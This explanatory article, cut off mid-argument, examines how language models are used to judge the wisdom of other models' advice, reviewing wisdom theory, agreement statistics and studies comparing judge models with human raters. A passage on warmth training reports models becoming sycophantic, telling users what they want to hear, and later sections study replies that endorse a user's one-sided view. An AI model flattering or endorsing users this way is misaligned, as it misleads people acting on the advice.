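# Language models as judges of the wisdom of other models' advice

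## What does it mean for a language model to judge the wisdom of advice?

Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often use one model to grade what another has written. Researchers call this method LLM-as-a-judge. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) describes a common form of it, scoring against written criteria, as standard for open-ended text. Researchers now also apply the method to advice on personal and moral problems, which have no answer key.

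A small case shows the parts. Rudnev and Grossmann, in *Wisdom is a virtue*, ask their readers to imagine the offer of a once-in-a-lifetime job abroad and a partner who cannot relocate. Suppose someone in this position asks two language models what to do, and gets these (invented) answers:

> **Answer A.** Take the job. Chances like this rarely come twice, and a strong relationship will survive the distance. Agree on a visiting schedule before you leave.

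> **Answer B.** I don't know how firm "cannot relocate" is or how long it will last, and that matters a lot. I would ask your partner what the next two years would look like for each of you if you went and if you stayed. I would also ask the employer whether the start date can move. If nothing can change, you are choosing between two real losses, and I would talk about both with your partner before replying to the offer.

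A researcher gives a third model the dilemma and answer A, and asks it to rate how wise the answer is from 1 to 5. The model gives it a 2. In a fresh session, it gives answer B a 4. The researcher then shows the model both answers and asks which is wiser. It picks B, adding that A assumes facts the dilemma doesn't state and leaves the partner out of the decision.

The models that wrote A and B are the adviser models, and the model that graded their answers is the judge model. The 2 and the 4 are pointwise scores, which rate one answer on its own. The verdict for B over A is a pairwise comparison. All of these are wisdom ratings, which are any scores or preferences given by a person or a model that are meant to express how wise a piece of advice is.

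A pairwise comparison only ranks answers against each other, so B can beat A when both are foolish. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how models grade mathematics, notes that pairwise judgments are central to collecting the preferences that developers use in training, while pointwise scores matter wherever someone needs an absolute grade, as in educational feedback. A judge model may score answer A higher and still pick B when it compares them side by side, which is why *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) treats consistency between the two formats as a test of the judge. A narrower format checks for a single behaviour. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), the judge prompt contains a definition of the behaviour and an exchange of two messages, and the judge model marks whether the second message shows the behaviour.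 For advice, the judge model might mark whether the answer acknowledges that information is missing.

A score means little without a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that a rater applies to each answer. In the usual arrangement, described in *RubriX* (2026), a developer writes a description for every score level, typically 1 to 5. The judge model receives the question, the answer and sometimes a reference answer, and returns the level whose description fits best, along with written feedback. In the example of the job abroad, a criterion on humility might assign a 1 to advice that "recommends firmly and mentions no missing fact" and a 5 to advice that "names the facts that would change the recommendation". The same criteria can be used to score a single answer or to compare two. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), the judge model makes one judgment per criterion for each answer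 in both cases, and when there are two answers, the system then works out a preference.

### Why researchers use model judges

Human rating is slow and expensive. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* cites a cost of $0.0022 per token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and a pace of 260 tokens a minute. At those rates, rating 10,000 pairs of answers, with 500 tokens per pair, would cost $11,000 and take about 320 hours. A developer would have to pay again after each change to the adviser model. The paper calls the computing cost of automated evaluation negligible by comparison.

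Model judges also make a procedure easy to repeat. A developer can keep the judge model, prompt and rubric fixed and use them on next year's adviser, whereas a group of human raters is hard to reassemble. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisers in everyday dilemmas, used GPT-4.1-mini as its judge at temperature 0, which removes most random variation from a model's output. The judge had to identify which value each reply appealed to and which option it recommended, and to rate the reply for fidelity and decisiveness. It passed 66 of 72 replies but was not asked to rate their wisdom. A fixed procedure can still give inconsistent results. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) cites work on computer code in which verdicts varied at random and across models, and it limits the case for model judges to settings with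 well-defined criteria, which wisdom may not have.

Qualified human judges are also scarce. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological testing applied to models, reports that researchers use human scorers when they need strict adherence to a testing manual, and models when they need flexibility and scale. But no profession certifies its members to judge whether someone should move abroad without their partner. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which compares model advice with Reddit advice on everyday well-being, recruited teachers, human-resources staff, fitness coaches and counsellors to rate answers without knowing their source. The researchers call these raters experts but concede that they may not technically be. They used human raters because they think automated methods can miss the human perceptions that determine whether a person understands and follows advice.

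### What a wisdom rating should capture

*Wisdom*, an encyclopedia entry (Grossmann, 2024), describes wisdom as sound judgment in complex situations. It separates wisdom from knowledge because a wise person applies knowledge judiciously, and does not just have a lot of it. This is a reasonable description but a poor rubric, since two raters could accept it and still disagree about every answer.

*Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, including Grossmann, gives a more usable definition. It defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which are problems that analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve. The choice about the job abroad is intractable for three separate reasons. Career and love have no common scale, the move may change what the person wants, and nobody can list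 all the ways the next five years might go.

On their account, people handle such problems with two layers of strategy. Object-level strategies produce candidate solutions. Many of them are rules of thumb, which contradict each other, as "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" do. So people also need metacognitive strategies to manage the object-level ones. They use these to seek missing information, choose between conflicting rules and check whether the result makes sense. Answer A uses a single rule of thumb (chances rarely come twice) and no metacognitive strategy.

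According to the article, theories of wisdom converge on four metacognitive skills. Each skill corresponds to something a reader can see in advice about the job.

- Intellectual humility is awareness of what one does and does not know. Answer B opens with it.
- Context sensitivity means fitting the advice to this case. A partner who is tied to the city for eight months by a training course calls for different advice from one who cares for a dying parent.
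- Interest balancing gives weight to what each person stands to gain or lose, now and later.
- Perspective integration brings the different views of the situation together, so that the partner's account of the move shapes the recommendation and does not just get a polite mention.

Johnson and colleagues add that wisdom involves more than these skills, since most theories also include concern for others and the common good. Still, the four skills are enough for a working definition. A wisdom rating should measure how far a piece of advice shows them on a problem that nobody can settle by calculation. Grossmann, quoted in Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom*, thinks that breaking wisdom into specific strategies like these is what makes it concrete enough for machines.

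Human raters have applied a rubric of roughly this sort to chatbots. In *Dear AI*, a 2024 article for the BBC, Robson describes how Grossmann gave GPT-4 and Claude Opus problems based on letters to the advice column Dear Abby. His research assistants scored the replies from 0 to 3 on separate dimensions of wise reasoning. One letter came from a newly married woman whose husband insisted that they go to bed at the same time. GPT-4's reply scored 2 each for recognising that things could change, seeking compromise and predicting how the conflict might resolve, but 0 for both intellectual humility and considering different perspectives. Reporting only the average of 1.2 would have hidden that pattern. Grossmann called the exercise "quick and dirty", so it is better evidence of how such a rubric works than of how wise GPT-4 was.

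The four skills also match fairly well what ordinary people mean by wisdom. Rudnev and Grossmann report a study in which 2,707 people from 16 cultural groups compared ten fictional characters, including a scientist and a schoolteacher, on 19 ways of handling a hard situation, and then rated how wise each character was. Two dimensions explained the ratings: reflective orientation, which covers logic, emotional control and the use of past experience, and socio-emotional awareness, which covers care for others, listening and the handling of uncertain social situations. Participants rated characters who were strong on both as the wisest.

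Johnson and colleagues argue that an evaluation of wisdom must cover the reasoning process as well as the outcome, and warn that a model's output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A judge model is normally given only the text of the advice, so there is dispute over whether its scores can measure wisdom or only the appearance of it.

### Qualities that are easy to mistake for wisdom

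The reply "Your work visa will not cover your partner, who would need a separate application" could be true and still not help the person with the job offer choose. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) measured this gap between correctness and usable advice in a setting with a right answer. It took explanations of why a system had denied a request and checked whether changing exactly the facts that an explanation named would get the request allowed. Three judge models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for correctness, but those ratings hardly distinguished the explanations that would work from the ones that would not. The chance that a working explanation outscored a failing one was between 0.56 and 0.62, where 0.5 is a coin toss. When the prompt asked directly about the effect of the change, two of the judges reached 0.97 and 0.92, while the weakest reached 0.67. The wording of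 the criterion therefore mattered a great deal. Only an exact check revealed which judges could handle the better question, and no such check exists for advice about the job offer.

Helpfulness is closer to wisdom and probably easier to confuse with it. "Get the offer in writing, ask for a relocation allowance, and rent near the office for the first three months" is practical and clear, but it helps someone carry out a decision they have not yet made. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes an instruction for judge models to score helpfulness from 1 to 5, based on whether the answer fits what the user needs, how deep its insight goes, how practical and clear its guidance is, and how well it deals with the question. The relocation advice could score well on most of these criteria. None of them covers the interests of anyone except the user, or whether the adviser knew enough to advise.

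A model might reply warmly, "You have worked so hard for this. Trust your heart, and anyone who truly loves you will understand." The reply is kind, but its last clause may well be false. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training also made models more sycophantic, meaning readier to tell users what they want to hear. Someone who is about to leave is badly served by that, even if it feels good at the time.

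Popularity is harder to interpret because a vote does not record the voter's reasons. "You only regret the chances you didn't take" would probably win some votes, even though it would suit any dilemma. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment in which participants preferred ChatGPT's advice to that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the Ethicist column in *The New York Times*, 59.6% of the time. Their preference could reflect better judgment in ChatGPT's advice or a smoother style.

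A preference alone is weak evidence about any particular quality of an answer, including wisdom, because people can agree on what two answers are like and disagree on which is better. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people and 21 models compared two answers to a request for life lessons. One read "Don't work harder than the student for their success"; the other was a longer reflection on learning from hardship. All seven people found the first more concise and the second warmer and better justified, but five preferred the second, one preferred the first and one chose neither. Of the models, 15 preferred the second and six the first.

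### How to measure agreement between raters

Since nobody can look up the true wisdom of an answer, researchers mostly check a judge model by comparing it with people. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers to which both raters give the same verdict. It flatters raters who use one verdict most of the time. Suppose two raters each sort 100 answers into wise and not wise:

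| | Rater 2: wise | Rater 2: not wise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: wise | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Rater 1: not wise | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 67 + 7 = 74 answers, and 74% looks respectable. But each rater calls 80% of answers wise. If they handed out those verdicts at random, they would both say "wise" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and both say "not wise" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, which makes 68% agreement by luck. Kappa subtracts the luck:

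kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.68) / 0.32 ≈ 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so 0.19 is poor. The table shows that the problem is in the rejections. The second rater rejected only 7 of the 20 answers that the first rejected, and random verdicts would have produced 4, so these raters can't be relied on to catch unwise advice.

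Quiz-style questions, by contrast, have known right answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a judge model matched one human rater on 90.2% of gradings of such questions, with a kappa of 0.814. Chance alone would produce about 47% agreement, well below what was observed.

Scores on a scale need other measures as well. Correlation shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, with 1 for a perfect match in pattern and 0 for none. It ignores any constant difference in how generously two raters score. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), a general grading study that did not involve advice, compared a human annotator with a Gemini 2.0 Flash judge on 1,238 responses. On one criterion the correlation was 0.883, but the two gave the same score only 22.1% of the time because the judge averaged 1.56 and the human 0.77. Such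 a judge could rank answers quite well, but its scores would be a poor basis for deciding which answers pass. On another criterion the two agreed exactly on 59.8% of responses, but a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses was only 0.112. The human's average on that criterion was 0.054, so the human gave nearly every response a zero.

The intraclass correlation measures how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the raters. The form that measures absolute agreement is lower when one judge is consistently more generous, whereas ordinary correlation is unaffected. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports both for 300 samples of model behaviour. For guardedness, the correlation between people and judge models was 0.60 and the intraclass correlation was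 0.51; for deference, they were 0.14 and 0.12. Agreement rose substantially when the researchers averaged the scores for each model, as one would expect, since errors on single answers partly cancel. A judge can therefore be good enough to rank adviser models but still be unreliable on the single answer a person is about to act on.

### Direct studies and their stand-ins

Few studies have had a model rate wisdom itself. The closest is probably *Shadows of wisdom* (Stavropoulos, Crone and Grossmann, 2024), in which GPT-4 and other models looked for intellectual humility, perspective-taking, open-mindedness and the search for compromise in narratives by 347 Canadian and American adults about a conflict at work. The best models matched expert coders well, with a median kappa of 0.80, though the leading classifiers did somewhat worse on humility. But labelling components of wisdom in people's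 reflections on their own conflicts is quite different from ranking another model's advice. Johnson and colleagues cite the study in the preprint of their article when they suggest that models could score other models' answers to wisdom tasks, provided the scores converge.

Other studies measure wisdom without asking a model to judge advice. *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) gives models an average practical wisdom score of 90.4 out of 100, based on their own responses to a questionnaire. *Modeling Wise Decision Making* (2025) scores the wisdom of people's answers to dilemmas using linguistic markers and 21 fixed rules, without a judge model.

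Most of the evidence therefore comes from studies of related qualities, such as the general quality of advice and emotional support. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gives better advice* reports on a 2023 study in which 404 people compared ChatGPT's answers with those of advice columnists and found the model's more balanced, comprehensive, empathetic and helpful. Balance is much more central to wisdom than comprehensiveness is. In *Language Model Council* (2024), models compared responses to dilemmas that tested emotional intelligence, and they most often gave actionability as the reason for their preference. That criterion might well favour answer A, which tells the person what to do, over answer B, which tells them to ask questions first.

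A third quality that judges rate is counselling skill. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), judge models and people rated how well a model's refusals drew on psychology. The judge models agreed with people less about this than about whether the reply was a refusal. The researchers suspect that people applied psychological theory in general, while the judge models assessed whether the reply was reasonable given the little that the user had written.

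## How closely do model judges agree with human raters of advice?

The better judge models agree with trained raters about what a reply does, such as whether it takes the user's side, roughly as well as trained raters agree with each other. Agreement tends to be weaker about which reply is better. Both findings depend heavily on which answers the researchers picked for the comparison, so each figure below comes with its setting.

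### Two judge models, two trained annotators and 94 lay raters

The most direct evidence concerns emotional support, which only partly overlaps with wisdom. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reply to 2,991 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two judge models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, then scored the replies, and both gave usable scores to 8,930 of them.

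Their rubric has nine behaviours, which fall into three groups. Suppose the person with the job offer abroad writes, "My partner won't move. They have never taken my career seriously." A reply soothes if it tells the user that this must hurt. It reframes if it suggests that the partner may be afraid of starting again in a strange city. It endorses if it agrees that the partner clearly has no respect for the user's career, which turns a guess about someone's motives into a fact. (These replies are invented.)

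Soothing has little to do with wisdom. Endorsing is more relevant, because an adviser who has heard one side and treats the matter as settled lacks intellectual humility and perspective integration, which Johnson and colleagues list among the skills of a wise person. But Chi and colleagues point out that moral agreement can be the right response to someone who has been treated unfairly.

For each behaviour, a rater decides whether it is present and, if it is, rates its strength from 1 to 4. An absent behaviour scores 0, and a group's score is the mean of the scores for its three behaviours. The judge models were instructed to describe what the reply does and to ignore whether it was the right thing to say. Neither judge had to decide which reply gave the best advice, so the study measures only agreement about what the replies do.

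To check the judges, the researchers recruited two annotators from their university's professional counselling programme. The annotators scored 60 replies to 20 posts without knowing which instruction had produced a reply or how the models had scored it. The researchers also had 94 American adults each read one post and rate its three replies using a version of the rubric adapted for lay people. Each reply got about three lay ratings.

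| Raters compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with expert | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Max with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay average with the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| One lay rater with another | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The first four rows are quadratically weighted kappas, which penalise a disagreement by the square of its size, so a pair of scores of 1 and 3 is penalised four times as much as a pair of 1 and 2. The last row is an intraclass correlation for single raters.

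The experts agreed well about soothing but poorly about endorsing. With only 60 replies, the 0.40 for endorsing is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The rubric may cause some of the disagreement. One of the endorsing behaviours is agreement with the user's reading of events, and its yes-or-no question asks whether the reply presents a motive or an outcome as fact. Yet the lowest strength rating for the same behaviour describes a reply that repeats the user's interpretation and clearly marks it as the user's own. If a reply said "So from where you stand, your partner doesn't value your work," two careful raters could both follow the rubric, and one could mark the behaviour as absent while the other gave it a 1.

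### Why a judge can match the average better than the experts match each other

On endorsing, both judge models agreed with the experts' average at 0.63 or above, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.40. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models are better than the experts, because averaging removes some of each annotator's idiosyncrasies and so makes the average easier to match.

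For example, one expert gives a reply a 1, the other gives it a 3, and the judge gives it a 2. The experts are two points apart, but the judge is only one point from each and matches their average exactly. If the experts' errors are independent, they cancel in this way across the whole set of replies.

The size of the effect can be estimated by treating the kappas as correlations, which is rough but good enough here. Call the correlation between the two experts r, and assume that their scores are equally spread out. Then

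agreement with the average = agreement with a single expert / √((1 + r) / 2)

For endorsing, r is 0.40 and the divisor is 0.84, so the judges' 0.63 and 0.65 correspond to about 0.53 and 0.54 with a single expert. Both are above 0.40 but well inside the confidence interval for the experts, so these data don't show that the models judge endorsement more reliably than a trained person does. A second counsellor would probably have been a better judge than the models of soothing and reframing. The same correction puts the models at 0.64 to 0.68 on soothing, where a second expert reaches 0.80, and at 0.60 to 0.65 on reframing, where a second expert reaches 0.69.

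The choice of replies also matters. Each of the three endorsing behaviours appeared in 19% to 40% of replies in the full set, compared with 80% to 93% for the soothing behaviours. A random sample of 60 would have contained few strong cases of endorsing, so the researchers drew replies from across the range of endorsement scores. This is sensible, since a test needs some clear positives, but it also tends to raise kappa, because raters agree more easily on a set with many extreme cases than on one where nearly every score is close to zero.

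The researchers also used Qwen's own scores to define that range, which could favour Qwen because the sample is spread out according to those scores. Claude did just as well, although its scores played no part in the selection. This is only partly reassuring, because the two judges agreed with each other on endorsing at 0.75, so a sample spread out for one will be fairly spread out for the other. The 0.63 and 0.65 measure agreement on a sample with plenty of contrast, and agreement may well be lower on ordinary traffic.

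### What the lay raters missed

Lay raters are the raters most developers can afford, so it matters where they go wrong. Chi and colleagues found 30 cases in which both experts had marked an endorsing behaviour as present. A majority of the lay raters had also marked it in 18 of those cases (60%, confidence interval 42% to 75%). Where both experts saw no endorsing behaviour, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

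Lay raters made the opposite error with soothing. Their majorities caught 86% of the cases where experts saw soothing, but correctly recorded its absence in only 59% of the cases where experts saw none. People seem to find comfort in replies where counsellors find none, and to miss when a calm, friendly reply subtly favours one side. These raters made both errors even though they had the rubric in front of them and had been asked to look for these behaviours.

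Part of this is noise. When single lay raters agree as weakly as 0.08, an average of three is still unreliable. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one. It gives 0.21 for three lay raters and 0.57 for the two experts. A developer would need about 15 lay raters per reply to match the two experts' reliability on endorsement, or about six if the true reliability of one lay rater is at the top of its confidence interval. But adding raters reduces only random error. If people generally tend not to see endorsement, as the 60% suggests, an average of 15 will have the same bias.

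Overall helpfulness ratings didn't confirm the judge models' findings either. The judge models found that replies written as a friend endorsed more than the default replies, by 0.21 standard deviations, and that replies written as a therapist endorsed less, by 0.10. Lay raters gave the friend 2.87 out of 4 for helpfulness and the therapist 2.78, a difference well within the margin that the researchers had set in advance as negligible. The raters did notice a difference in voice. They correctly guessed which instruction had produced a reply 48% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, mostly because they recognised the therapist.

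The choice of human raters can decide the result of testing a judge of advice. The same Claude Sonnet 5 scores agreed with the experts' average on endorsing at 0.65 and with the lay average at 0.34. A developer who had only the lay ratings might have rejected a judge that the expert ratings support. Even agreement with experts may not show that a judge recognises wisdom. The lay raters were also reading advice meant for somebody else, and people in distress may read a reply to their own post quite differently.

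### Professional and financial advice

Law and finance are further from personal dilemmas, but they have recognised experts. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 questions of the kind that they or their clients would ask, such as whether to litigate or go to arbitration. For each question, the professional also wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria, each weighted from −10 to 10. A judge model marks whether an answer meets each criterion.

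Two experts and three judge models graded answers to 101 of these tasks. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, both OpenAI models from 2025, agreed with the experts about as well, at 0.605 and 0.603, while Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.535. Each judge's figure is the average of its agreement with each expert separately, which avoids the problem with averaged scores. The researchers then chose o4-mini because it was cheaper to run.

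The judges' task was fairly narrow, however. Each criterion had to test a single thing, contain everything a grader needs, and be objective enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. A second expert reviewed each rubric, and an automated check looked for criteria that broke the rules. Before the judge model graded anything, professionals had already decided what a good answer must contain and how much each part was worth. In the case of the job abroad, the judge would check whether a reply "asks how long the partner must stay in the city". People would already have made the decision that calls for wisdom, which is that this question matters, and matters more than the relocation allowance.

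Two experts reached a kappa of only 0.589 on criteria built to be objective, so about 0.6 may be close to the highest agreement that even a very good judge can reach on professional advice. The figure is not directly comparable with the 0.80 for soothing, because Chi and colleagues used a kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement, and near misses cannot occur when a criterion is judged either met or not met.

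*Fund2Persona* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to an overall judgment of advice. The researchers built artificial financial advisers, each modelled on a real investment fund's published reports and holdings, and had them talk to 50 simulated investors over five turns. A judge model, GPT-5.4 Mini, compared pairs of advisers and chose which gave better advice. The researchers then showed some of the same comparisons to 15 people, five of them finance professionals and ten with investing experience. Each person saw ten randomly drawn pairs and could not declare a tie. The human raters chose the same adviser as the judge 78.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

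With 50% agreement expected by chance, 78.7% agreement gives a kappa of (0.787 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.57, which is close to the figures for law and finance. This is probably a little high, because the pool contained some easy pairs, including some with a rival adviser deliberately mismatched to the investor. Across all reported comparisons, the judge preferred the full version of the researchers' adviser about 71% of the time. If the human raters saw an even mix of these pairs and shared that general preference, they and the judge would agree about 59% of the time without looking at the particular conversation, and kappa would fall to about 0.48.

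The same 15 people agreed with the judge less on a second task, in which they read five market commentaries and picked the one closest to what the real fund manager had written. Their first choice matched the judge's 52.7% of the time, against 20% by chance, which is a kappa of about 0.41. Agreement may have been lower because the commentaries were hard to tell apart. No version stood out to the judge, which put each of the five first between 15% and 30% of the time. Having five options instead of two doesn't explain the drop, since kappa already allows for that. Park and colleagues call the study a pilot and claim only initial evidence from it. They compare each person with the judge but not with the other people, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is due to the judge.

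| Study | What the judge decided | How the items were chosen | Judge with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | How strongly a reply endorses the user's view | Spread across one judge's endorsement scores | 0.63 and 0.65, with an average of two experts | 0.40 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Criteria written to be objective | 0.54 to 0.61, with single experts | 0.59 |
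| Park and colleagues, advice | Which adviser is better | Random draw that includes easy pairs | About 0.48 to 0.57, with single people | Not compared |
| Park and colleagues, commentary | Which of five texts is closest to a real one | Random draw of similar texts | About 0.41, with single people | Not compared |

The last two rows are converted from percentages. The table is too small and too mixed for ranking the studies, but as one would expect, agreement is higher when the answers differ a lot and when somebody has already broken the judgment into small questions. It is lower when the answers are close and the judge must say which is best. Developers most need the judge in that situation, because two versions of a good adviser model usually differ only slightly.

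### Telling the judge what a good answer would ask

Researchers can give a judge some of the experts' knowledge without writing a full rubric. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) study whether adviser models detect how little information they have about the person they are advising. Their opening example is a user who asks whether to take a job offer but doesn't mention a partner who has just lost work or a child struggling with a change of school.

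The researchers wrote 30 requests for advice on health, money, parenting, relationships and careers, and annotated each by hand with two lists. The first list has facts that an answer tailored to the person should use or ask about. The second, usually two or three items long, has facts without which the advice could be unsafe. For someone who wants to train for a marathon, the first list includes the time available for training and the second includes heart conditions. Only the judge model, GPT-5.2, saw the lists. It counted how many of the missing facts each reply brought up, and rated the reply for usefulness, sycophancy and harm.

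Of the studies here, this one probably comes closest to measuring intellectual humility in advice. Without the lists, a judge would have to work out what the adviser overlooked. As Litvak and Liu say, it would then test only for gaps it could already identify. A judge that misses the relevance of the partner's job will find nothing wrong with advice that ignores it. With the list, the judge only has to read, which the studies above suggest judge models do fairly well. But the judge can only be as wise as the lists, and somebody has to write one for every dilemma.

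Their results also show that making advice safer can make it less useful. The researchers gave adviser models a prompt that names six kinds of personal circumstance, such as health and dependants, and marks each as unknown. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, then raised 3.53 missing facts per reply instead of 1.76, and the share of its replies that the judge rated harmful fell from 19.0% to 3.7%. But its usefulness rating also fell, from 2.95 to 2.65 out of 5. The researchers attribute such losses to the model asking questions before it answers. Whether the new replies are better overall depends on how much weight a rater gives each of these measures, and a model judge and a person can easily weigh them differently even when they agree on every score.

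### Same reading, different choice

*JudgeProfile*, released in September 2026, is a study of this kind of difference. It separates perception, meaning how a judge compares two answers on particular attributes such as clarity or warmth, from prioritisation, meaning how much weight the judge gives each attribute in its final choice. In the study, 21 judge models compared 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes one at a time. The pairs come from 17 public collections of general grading data, so applying the results to advice is mostly extrapolation.

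When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. In one case, about home workouts, 19 judges read the answers the same way but split eight to eleven over which was better because they gave different weight to the answers' qualities. All 19 rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable verdict on insight rated the first more insightful.

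The researchers describe a judge's choice with a simple statistical model. Each attribute comparison becomes a number, positive if the first answer has more of the attribute and negative if the second does. The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the judge picks the first answer. The researchers choose the weights that best predict the judge's actual verdicts.

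In the example of the two replies about the job abroad, two raters might agree that answer A is more decisive and answer B is more humble. Each attribute counts as +1 for the answer that has more of it and −1 for the other. If the first rater gives decisiveness a weight of 2 and humility a weight of 1, answer A scores 2 − 1 = +1 and wins. If the second rater reverses the weights, answer A scores 1 − 2 = −1 and loses. The raters disagree because they weight the attributes differently, so they could go through the replies together line by line without finding the source of their disagreement.

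The fitted weights seem to be a real feature of each judge. When the researchers fitted them separately on two halves of the data, each judge's weights were nearly the same, with reliabilities from 0.911 to 0.986. The average correlation between different judges was only 0.609. Even two models from the same Google series had different priorities, so the choice between them could matter when judging advice about a marriage, for example. Gemma-3-27B put more weight on empathy than on correctness, while Gemma-4-31B put more weight on following instructions than on correctness.

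People also agree more about individual attributes than about overall choices, as they did over the request for life lessons described earlier. Across the 21 cases that the researchers selected because models disagreed, the seven human raters agreed on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices.

That 92.8% contrasts with the study by Chi and colleagues, in which lay raters could barely agree on whether a reply endorsed the user's view. Part of the difference comes from the task, since it is much easier to say which of two contrasting answers is warmer than to say how strongly a single answer does something subtle. Part comes from selection, since the human study used 23 hand-picked cases and 55 attribute comparisons. On the model side, the 85.9% leaves out every comparison in which a judge's choice changed when the answers swapped places. Agreement also varies a lot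 by attribute. When judge models chose different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% about factual accuracy and 68.4% about the quality of the strategy. Judging the quality of a strategy is much closer to judging wisdom than noticing warmth is. So raters probably agree on the more visible features of advice, and agree less on those that take judgment to see.

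Different weights can't explain everything, but they suggest a simple fix. The researchers kept each judge's attribute comparisons and learned new weights from examples that already had a preferred answer. Average agreement with the preferred answers on fresh examples rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of this gain came from one collection with unusually clear differences in style; without it, the gain was 3.99 percentage points. In the three collections where they varied the number of examples, most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256.

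Listing priorities in a rubric gives less control over a judge than setting their weights directly. For each judge and collection, the researchers took the six attributes with the most weight and compared listing them in the judge's prompt with setting their weights. Setting the weights did better for three of the four judges tested and about equally well for the fourth. The researchers note that a rubric names the criteria but leaves the judge to decide what to do when criteria conflict. A developer who adds "intellectual humility" to a rubric can't be sure it will outweigh "gives clear, practical steps".

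This kind of repair moves a judge towards the preferences of whoever supplied the examples. These preferences differ between collections, with the preferred answers tending to be more verbose in one and less verbose in another. No set of weights is neutral, and for advice, choosing counsellors' weights over users', for example, would change which adviser model wins.

### Unorthodox advice in an early test

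An older result suggests another case in which model judges and people may disagree. Liu, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models*, used GPT-4 to help people decide what to say in eight difficult situations, such as an argument in a marriage or haggling with an artisan over a vase. For each situation, GPT-4 produced four pieces of advice, three conventional and one that the prompt asked to be unorthodox. It then wrote messages that followed the advice, and compared the messages in pairs while simulating the people who would hear them. A group of 652 people in the UK scored messages from 0 to 10 on how well they would serve the speaker's goal, and each message received 20 ratings.

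GPT-4 was therefore judging messages built on advice, not the advice itself. Its choices agreed with the human averages on 63% to 78% of pairs in five situations and 53% in bargaining. In the two dating situations, agreement was 41% and 43%, below the 50% expected by chance.

In the bargaining case, Liu and colleagues traced the problem to the unorthodox suggestion, which was to offer the artisan promotion on social media in return for a discount. GPT-4's top-ranked message included this offer, but people rated messages with the offer lower on average (5.56) than messages without it (6.20). When the researchers removed the messages with the offer, agreement rose from 53% to 69%.

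They removed it after seeing that it caused the disagreement, so some rise was expected, and the 69% is not a fair estimate of how GPT-4 would do on new bargaining advice. The explanation also doesn't cover the dating situations, where the researchers report no similar fix. In seven of the eight situations, the human raters disagreed more among themselves about messages based on unorthodox advice than about the others. A judge may therefore have a less settled human verdict to match when the advice is unusual.

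That doesn't fully explain the vase result, because the human averages differed by 0.64 points, too much to attribute to chance, and GPT-4 preferred the advice with the lower average. Perhaps offering publicity sounds more attractive in text about selling than it does to people who imagine doing it, but the study was not designed to test this. As in the later work, agreement rose with the gap between the human averages, and in four of the situations it reached 80% once the gap was large enough.

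GPT-4 is several generations old, so its failure here is weak evidence about the judges of 2026. Chi and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues, and Park and colleagues do not report agreement separately for conventional and unconventional answers, so their newer studies don't settle whether current judges fail in the same way. A developer could test this with little extra work by adding some unusual but defensible answers to the sample that human raters score. Leaving them out would make the test less useful because it would make a judge look better. In the 2023 study, people rated the messages based on unorthodox advice higher than the rest in four of the eight situations, and in two of them the top-rated message was based on such advice.

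## Does agreement with people show that a judge recognises wisdom?

Suppose a developer finds a judge model whose scores agree closely with those of a panel of counsellors. It is tempting to conclude that the judge can tell wise advice from unwise advice. The reasoning goes like this:

1. People give higher ratings to wiser advice.
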